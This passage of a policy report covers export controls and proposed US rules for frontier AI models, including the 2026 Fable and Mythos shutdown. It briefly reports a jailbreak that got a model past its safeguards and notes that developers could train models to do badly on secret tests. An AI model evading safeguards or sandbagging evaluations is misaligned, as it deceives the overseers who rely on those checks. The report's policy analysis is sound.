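This reply supports copying aviation's procedures but not its numerical target, since nobody could yet justify a claim that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours of use. Learning from experience could also cause more harm in AI. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, each of which killed at most several hundred people. An AI regulator trying to prevent far larger disasters would have to learn mostly from near misses, so developers would need to report those even when nobody outside the company had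 noticed them.

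## Export-control classification

Export-control classification depends on a product's technical features and involves no finding on safety. An exporter can therefore sometimes classify a product in an afternoon, while an aircraft maker may spend five years showing that a design is safe. The American rules are the most useful to examine in detail because the United States has already tried to fit AI models into its export-control system.

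### Two agencies and two lists

The State Department controls exports of weapons and other military items, which it lists on the United States Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use items, which American Action Forum, a think tank, describes as commodities, software or technology with both commercial and military applications. BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and has its own list, the Commerce Control List.

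An exporter checks the munitions list first, since the State Department's rules are generally stricter. If it isn't clear which agency is responsible, the exporter can ask the State Department for a formal ruling.

Each entry on the Commerce list has a five-character classification number. For example, 2B001 covers certain machine tools:

- The 2 stands for materials processing, one of ten broad categories.
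- The B stands for production and test equipment. Software has a D in this position, and technology, meaning technical know-how, has an E.
- The last three digits identify the entry.

Measurements define most of entry 2B001. It covers a milling machine with five coordinated axes and less than a metre of travel if the machine can return to the same position to within 0.9 micrometres. Officials chose accuracy as the criterion because makers of nuclear weapons and missiles need very accurate parts.

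Items under BIS's jurisdiction that match no entry go into a residual class called EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations. Most consumer goods belong there. Companies can usually ship EAR99 items without a licence, though not to embargoed countries, to certain buyers or for certain uses.

### From a class to a licence

Classification is the first step in working out whether an exporter needs a licence. Each entry lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security or nuclear proliferation, and the exporter checks a country chart to see whether those reasons trigger a licence requirement for the destination. An accurate milling machine can generally go to a factory in Germany without a licence, but needs one to go to China. The exporter then checks the buyer, the intended use and whether a licence exception applies. If a licence is needed, BIS consults other departments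 and may approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

A machine tool has the same classification whether it will make hip implants or centrifuge parts. The officials who write the control list consider dangerous uses once for a whole class of products, and the exporter then only has to measure the product. Much of the list comes from international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members change their common list by consensus. Sharing a list makes it harder for a buyer to get the same machine from another country, but requiring consensus makes the list slow to change.

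### The exporter usually decides

Companies normally classify their own products, whereas a drug company cannot approve its own drug. A company can face a civil penalty for even an honest misclassification, so it has some reason to be careful. It can also ask BIS for an official classification by submitting the product's specifications. That ruling applies to the product as described, and a redesign may change its class.

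Measurements alone can't settle every classification, because many entries cover parts or software "specially designed" for a listed item. Since 2013 the regulations have defined this phrase with a two-stage test. The first stage covers an item if its development gave it the properties that produce the controlled performance, or if it is a part, accessory or piece of software for use with a listed item. The second stage excludes some of these items, such as ordinary screws and washers, parts equivalent to ones already used in uncontrolled products, and parts and software that a company developed for general purposes, with no particular product in mind. To qualify for the last of these exclusions, the company needs records from the time of development that prove the general purpose.

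That release makes sense for a power cable, but it works badly for AI. The Commerce list covers software specially designed to create or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. A developer that trained a model on every kind of programming task could argue that it had not specially designed the model for intrusion, even if the model broke into networks better than the listed tools. The argument might fail if the developer had deliberately trained the model for hacking. Otherwise, the generality that makes a model hard to review would help the developer, because the test depends mainly on what the developer set out to make.

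### Controls on unlisted items

A list can't cover everything that might help a weapons programme, so BIS also has catch-all controls. An exporter who knows the buyer will use an unlisted item for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for certain missiles, needs a licence. Knowledge includes being aware that such use is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. BIS also publishes an Entity List of organisations to which many or all exports need a licence.

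CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gives an example of how these controls could apply to AI. A foreign company plans to send an American AI model to another firm overseas, and BIS believes the recipient might use it to develop a missile. BIS can tell the company, orally or in writing, that it needs a licence, even if the model would otherwise not require one. BIS would probably refuse the application.

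The hospital supplier from the earlier example could probably send its fine-tuned model to a clinic in Canada without a licence. It would need one if it knew that the customer planned to use the model's coding skills in a missile programme, even though the weights and their classification would be the same. Catch-all controls therefore handle a product's many uses better than a list does, if someone knows what the buyer intends. They are much less useful when the buyer lies or the developer has millions of anonymous customers.

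### Exports that stay inside the country

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule exempts permanent residents, but showing a controlled document to an engineer on a work visa may require a licence.

If BIS controlled a model's weights in this way, the rule would affect the developer's staff more than its customers, because customers who use a model through an app never receive the weights, while foreign researchers at the company might work with them every day. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and later make it hard for American companies to recruit foreign talent.

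A model's answers may also be controlled technology, even if the model itself is not on any list. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that existing law clearly covers AI outputs, because both agencies define technical information by its content, not its author. A detailed design for a missile guidance system has the same status whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The legal argument is strong, but it again raises the problem of unforeseen uses, because a developer who can classify a file of weights still can't classify every answer before the model gives it.

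The rule may also hinder safety testing. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that regulations meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can help with a pathogen may obtain controlled information, and could then need a licence to show it to a foreign colleague.

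### "Is informed" letters

Changing the control list usually takes a published rule, but BIS can act much faster by sending a particular company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for specified products, destinations or customers. The requirement applies at once, and Rozenshtein notes that BIS doesn't have to invite public comment first.

In August 2022 the US government used this power to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips, then the leading processors for AI, to China without a licence. BIS published a general rule on advanced chips that October. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence for the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed to comply with the earlier limits. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that BIS has been using these letters more often, and thinks this makes the requirements more volatile and easier to reverse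 suddenly.

Speed is useful when officials discover a danger after a product has gone on sale. But a letter affects only the company that receives it, and competitors with similar products may not learn why it was sent or what would trigger another. The government first used such a letter against AI models in June 2026, when it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that it remains unsettled whether using a model remotely is an export.

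### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Like an AI model, encryption software is general-purpose, since the same program can protect a bank transfer, a love letter or a military order. Until 1996 the US government kept most strong encryption on the munitions list. American intelligence agencies wanted to continue reading foreign messages, and strong encryption would prevent this regardless of what the messages said.

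Officials used key length as their technical test. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about a trillion. Each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. In the 1990s companies could export products with 40-bit keys fairly easily, so Netscape offered a browser with stronger encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad.

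In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 a graduate student in California broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The permitted products no longer gave customers much protection, while foreign companies were free to sell stronger ones. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

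President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list in late 1996. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to most customers after a single technical review.

A version of that review still exists for some encryption products. The company sends BIS a classification request that describes the encryption methods, the key lengths, how the product manages keys and whether users can alter the encryption. The National Security Agency receives a copy. For many products, the company may start exporting 30 days after it submits the request, even if BIS has not replied, not counting days when BIS is waiting for more information. It still can't ship to embargoed countries, and some sensitive products, such as large network equipment, need a licence for many foreign government customers. Many ordinary products now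 need no advance review. Their makers classify these themselves and, in some cases, send BIS a yearly report.

Patches and new releases don't need another request if the encryption stays the same, but changes to the encryption methods usually do. BIS can make this distinction because the encryption is easy to identify within a program. A messaging company can redesign its menus or add video calls without affecting how the program encrypts a message.

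An AI regulator could copy the waiting period. A developer would submit a technical description and test results, and could release the model after 30 days unless the regulator objected. Deciding which updates need another review would be harder, because nobody can isolate the part of a model that holds its hacking ability, and training the model to write better code may also improve that ability.

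The quick encryption review also followed a political decision to let strong encryption spread. Reviewers no longer had to keep most strong products away from most foreign customers, so 30 days was enough to learn how a product worked and identify the sensitive cases. A reviewer who had to keep a dangerous model off the market would need more time, and a rule that automatically made release lawful after 30 days would be a serious weakness.

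### Model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS added the weights of some AI models to the Commerce Control List. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created class 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

The law firm Perkins Coie explains that BIS considered the amount of computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The Biden administration had already used such a threshold in its 2023 executive order on AI, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins:

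operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model with a trillion weights reaches 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). With 16 trillion tokens, it would use 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations and fall just outside the class, although it would probably be almost as capable.

The new class required a licence for exports to every country, but BIS then removed the requirement for many of them. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes three tiers of destination. The first was the United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany. Companies based there could store controlled weights in most other countries without a licence if the data centre met strict security standards. BIS would normally refuse a licence for other exports of these weights outside the first tier. China, Russia and other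 countries in the third tier were not supposed to receive the weights at all.

BIS also claimed control over closed models trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American rules. Nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology, so the claim covered most of the world's large closed models. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce it or that foreign developers would even hear of it.

Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best published model. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time, and there was little point in requiring a licence for a closed model weaker than one anyone could download for free. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left most open-source development outside the controls. A foreign laboratory that couldn't obtain the weights of a closed American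 model could still download the best published model.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule's main requirements on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, so the classification for model weights was never really tested.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

Later evidence suggests that the class would have missed models it was meant to cover. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic could have sent the weights of those models abroad without a licence under 4E091, even to some third-tier countries, unless a catch-all control applied.

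In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) says the figure includes the training that follows a model's main training run, and calls the news very bad for proposed international agreements based on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not all, so Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded the threshold. He guesses that Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods could produce an equally capable model with about a third as many. If those guesses are right, the threshold would have covered Fable 5 but might miss an equally capable model from a later developer.

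*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts a number on the trend, with an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, after t years a developer needs only 10²⁶/6ᵗ operations to match a model that once took 10²⁶:

| Time after the rule | Operations for the same ability |
|---|---|
| At the start | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
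| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold in about 15 months on average. That rate may not hold for any particular dangerous ability, but even half that rate would soon make a fixed threshold obsolete. Gibson Dunn had expected BIS to raise the threshold over time, presumably because training runs were growing, but BIS would have had to lower it to keep covering models as capable as those it covered in January 2025.

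EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations for safety rules. He said it was about 100 times below the level of leading models and could burden smaller developers. That implies roughly 10²⁷ operations for leading models, which looks too high for most of the Claude models that Kaplan describes, but his point about smaller firms still holds. As training becomes more efficient, a threshold low enough to cover every dangerous model will also cover many harmless ones.

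Key length had the same weakness, because a 40-bit key gave much less protection once computers became faster. It was still a better test than training compute, since anyone could calculate how much work a given key would take to break. The accuracy limit for milling machines is better still, because a weapons maker needs the accuracy itself. Training compute measures only how much computation went into a model, and the same amount can produce models of very different ability, depending on the developer's data and methods.

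Kaplan also discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computation, so a limit based on it would account for improvements in methods that undermine a compute threshold. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models could have the same loss and differ greatly in how well they break into computers. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

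BIS could instead define a class by what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. That would track danger much more closely. But someone would have to test the model before classifying it, and a weak result might only mean that the testers used poor instructions or tools. Classification would be slower and more like the reviews of drugs and aircraft. A sensible compromise is to use compute, spending or loss to decide which models to test, and to base any restriction on the results. The threshold for testing can be low, because a harmless model above it needs only a test, not a licence for every export.

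### Controls on published weights

Even a good classification test does little to control weights that anyone can already download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on such models, but only if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. American law offers several possible chokepoints, which differ considerably in how much they could achieve.

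The most effective time to act is before publication, while the developer still holds the only copies. Software published without restriction is ordinarily no longer subject to the Commerce rules, but since 2020 some files for making guns on 3D printers have remained controlled even after someone posts them online. BIS could write a similar exception for the weights of models with specified dangerous abilities, but it would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In 1999, a federal appeals court panel held that the rules on encryption source code violated the First Amendment, though the court later withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway.

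Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested in August 2025 that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models. Tech Policy Press published an argument that the government should not ban open models but should require their developers, like those of closed models, to reduce foreseeable risks.

After a model's weights are published, chips are the next obvious chokepoint. A hostile army may have the weights of a very large model and still lack the processors to run thousands of copies or train an improved version. On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that companies may need a licence to supply advanced chips, or access to them, if they know a customer will use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Chip controls do much less against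 a small group that needs only one copy or a smaller model that runs on ordinary equipment.

BIS can also control what Americans do with published weights. CSET notes that some restrictions apply to US citizens, residents and companies wherever they work. An American engineer who adapts a published model for a foreign missile programme may need a licence, even though nobody needs one to download the model. If a company fine-tunes a published model but keeps the new weights private, the ordinary rules can apply to that version again.

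These measures can slow a foreign buyer or developer that needs American chips or expertise, but American officials have no comparable way to stop a foreign developer from publishing its own weights. A BIS licence requirement on American models would not affect weights that the developer had already published. A commentary in Lawfare rejects the assumption that denying rivals American models will keep the United States ahead.

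## United States reviews of frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force two AI models off the market, although no federal law required anyone to review a model before release. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI. Until that spring, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, his administration had concentrated on staying ahead of China and removing rules it considered burdensome.

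### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, followed alarm over Mythos's hacking ability. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a review process.

The agencies had to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

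The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, reports that the president dropped that version after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers relative to China.

The FDA uses its review time to learn about the drug, but early access to a model also gives banks and power companies time to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers get the model. The order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate those repairs. Delaying a release could therefore make it safer even if the model never changed and officials never reached a verdict on it.

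The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold.

The order states that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This disclaimer stops officials from treating the section as a source of licensing power, but does not limit any power they have under other laws. Another clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer could not sue to hold officials to the disclaimer.

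### Fable and Mythos go offline

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic says Fable has the stronger safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's description, quoted by Rozenshtein, the letter told it to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including employees of Anthropic who are foreign nationals. Anthropic can't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone.

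Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the government reversed itself in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the restrictions in another letter, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available again worldwide. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but the EU had lost it only days later.

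### The evidence and the standard

The government did not publish the June letter or its reasons. Outsiders know about the evidence only through conflicting statements from people on each side.

Both sides agree that someone found a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In the government's version, given by former White House AI adviser David Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, which he said made a cyber weapon operable. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Rozenshtein notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in Anthropic's product.

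Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws. The company said that the government had known of these flaws before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. R Street reports that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the faults in it, an ordinary use of such a model. It also quotes a security researcher who had seen the findings and thought the testers had asked the model what any defender would ask.

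The government and Anthropic were partly addressing different questions. The government was concerned with whether users could get past the safeguards, while Anthropic mainly answered that an attacker gained nothing new by doing so. If Anthropic was right about the flaws, the demonstration did little harm by itself, but it didn't show what a more determined user might get from a stronger model by the same method. A jailbreak that works on both GPT-5.5 and Fable is more dangerous on whichever model is better at hacking. An independent tester could have settled much of this by running the same requests on both models and comparing the results.

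The standard that officials applied is harder to find. The classified tests in the executive order were not due until 1 August, seven weeks after the letter, so officials may not yet have had a threshold to apply. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that Commerce most likely sent an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act. According to the article, Commerce can send such letters about activities that it finds may involve weapons of mass destruction. A model that helps find software flaws does not obviously fit that description, and Commerce did not explain the connection.

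Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world. It suggests that Commerce publish what the threat was, what a company must do to remove it, and how likely other models are to have the same weakness. Developers could then test their models against published criteria before a release, which Anthropic could not do in June.

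According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to act before they sent the letter, so it had a chance to respond. Once the letter arrived, Anthropic could negotiate or apply for a licence, but it had little prospect of a quick hearing before a neutral judge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, although a company can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional. Negotiation worked in less than three weeks, faster than most lawsuits, but produced no public finding on whether the shutdown had been justified.

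### Whether remote use is an export

The letter also depended on an unsettled legal question. A control on the weights alone would have covered some of Anthropic's foreign staff but not its customers, so barring every foreign user required a broader legal argument.

Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers may be controlled technology, such as information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks. But that argument justifies blocking only dangerous answers. If Anthropic's filters work, a French student who asks for help with a poem receives nothing that the regulations control. To justify blocking every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that the filters were too weak to rely on, and the two sides disputed whether they were.

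On the broadest view, using the model from abroad is an export. Past practice counts against that view, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign customers who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that the House thought a new law was necessary. The vote is only modest evidence that existing law doesn't cover remote access, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists. Commerce lifted the restriction before anyone had settled whether remote use counts as an export.

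Even if remote use is an export, a rule based on nationality is hard to apply to an online service. R Street points out that customers typically sign up with an email address and can disguise their location cheaply, and that an American can forward an answer to anyone. Its conclusion that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint goes too far, because Anthropic was able to cut off access within hours through its own servers. It is harder to shut out some users while still serving others.

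### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said it was limiting the release at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

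OpenAI waited 12 days for permission that no statute required. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, making the process voluntary in name only. OpenAI has not said it felt threatened, and it might have released the model in stages anyway. But any company considering a refusal in late June knew that Anthropic had reportedly refused a request and then lost its product overnight.

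This comes close to approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. Officials examined a model before release, and a company held it back until they agreed. But no law requires the tests and makes their results the basis of the decision. The power to forbid a release came from a different statute, and its limits are disputed.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) observes that outsiders still could not tell which models it covers, who may see it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's analysis, so the two pieces represent one critic's view. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials were still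 withholding the framework.

Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and some tests may reveal how American agencies break into computers. That reasoning doesn't apply to the rules of the process. Without revealing any test questions, officials could publish which kinds of model need testing, how long a review may take and how a company can contest the result.

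### The government's case and its critics

The government can make a reasonable case for acting as it did. A company can offer a model to millions of people on the day it launches, so officials who suspect a serious danger may have only days to respond. Congress had given them no procedure designed for AI, and export law allowed them to act at once. Sacks says they used it as a last resort, after Anthropic had prioritised keeping its consumer model on sale over safety. Even the Center for American Progress, a centre-left critic of the administration, accepts that a president may need to act against a dangerous model and says another administration might have done the same to Mythos.

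The Center objects mainly to one person having a secret power. The president's officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a trusted partner and refuse it to the Democrats. They could also delay one company's model while clearing a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's political answers. The Center offers these as possibilities and doesn't claim that any has happened. But without published rules or decisions, outsiders would find it hard to know.

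R Street, which favors free markets, reaches a similar conclusion. It says the June letter imposed the preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary framework. It also worries that foreign governments will conclude that Washington can switch off American models without notice, and will build or buy alternatives.

Both organisations suspect favouritism because of Anthropic's earlier dispute with the administration. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first American company to receive that label from it. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every day proved the Pentagon right to have cut ties with the company.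 The government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on rival models with comparable hacking capabilities.

The delay to GPT-5.6 weakens the suspicion somewhat, because OpenAI also had to wait despite being on better terms with the administration. But OpenAI received a request and could serve some customers in the meantime, while Anthropic received an order and had to shut down completely. Without published criteria, there is no way to tell whether this difference reflects the risks of the two models or the government's relations with the two companies.

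Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, is more concerned about the effect on allies. Foreign AI safety institutes and cyber defenders lost access along with everyone else, which deprived other governments of evidence about what the models could do. It also notes that stopping a model just before release doesn't slow the development of more capable ones. The developer still has the model and can use it inside the company.

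### What state laws require

The states have relied mainly on disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit severe risks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, explains the reasoning behind it. Legislators who act too early may lock in a bad rule, but waiting may leave the public exposed. California therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. The government then checks the companies' claims, and legislators can use what it learns to write better rules. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen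 its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI that does its own research.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes as the first such requirement in any state.

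California's law requires companies to disclose their precautions to officials and the public, and companies that break the disclosure rules face penalties. The law does not require anyone to approve a model before release. Disclosure and the threat of penalties may be enough to deter careless releases by firms that care about their reputation.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force, a White House body, has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. This brings in outside checks at least a year earlier than in Illinois. However, an auditor's objection would matter only if it stopped a model's release or gave someone with the power to stop it a reason to do so.

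### Proposals in Congress

Federal bills have changed quickly since the summer, particularly in how they treat the state laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered topics from AI literacy to frontier safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override the three states' frontier laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft reported in September that would also have overridden state AI laws. The draft would have given developers a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

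By December the three leading bills all left stronger state laws in place. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a model evaluation programme, and would let the government block a dangerous model. The bills differ in what a developer has to show and in what happens if the government does nothing.

| Bill | What the developer must show | Who examines the evidence | Who may block release |
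|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | That the model qualifies for approval | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI | That the model meets federal safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER (July version) | That safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable | A licensed verifier, for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |

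Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the **MONITOR** bill on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three bills that would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors working inside AI companies and argued that the law should require them.

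Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI bill in November and a draft text on 2 December. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, as Maloy is a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Testing before internal use matters because a company may use its strongest model for months before selling it.

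The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

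The Commerce Secretary would get that emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Developers could release several generations of models in that time. A new agency needs time to write standards and hire people who can apply them, but the bill could shorten the gap by letting evaluators start work before the standards are final, since their early findings would help the agency draft them.

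Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER bill in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Unlike the July version, the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. It contains no binding federal safety standards. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the July version in detail and gives the fullest account so far of how a federal emergency order might work.

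That version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later substantial modifications as well as the original training, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work between two runs. Developers of these models must report critical incidents and publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks by the time they deploy it. Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in recent spending on AI development must also publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check each year that they follow it.

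The strictest duties apply to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that roughly five companies qualify. Each must hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether its rules and safeguards are good enough, while the auditor checks whether the company follows its own rules. The verifier decides whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of roughly 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. It covers only harm from a model that helps with certain weapons, acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

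This resembles how the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects, but drug reviewers have trial data on both. A verifier would have to compare, for example, the value of a good programming assistant with the unknown probability of a disaster that has never happened. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, and the developer chooses its verifier and presumably pays it. The July version therefore calls for annual reports from the Government Accountability Office on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

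If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. Each order has to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

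Under these rules, the government could probably still have suspended Fable in June if it believed Sacks's account. It would have had to put its reasons in writing and, normally, give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem. Anthropic could have contested those reasons at a hearing. The July version also made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, which would have ruled out an export-control letter for the same purpose.

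The computing threshold could undermine all this. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it, so the Secretary could not have used this power against them, however dangerous they were. Trahan's office describes a power to raise the threshold by rule but not one to lower it.

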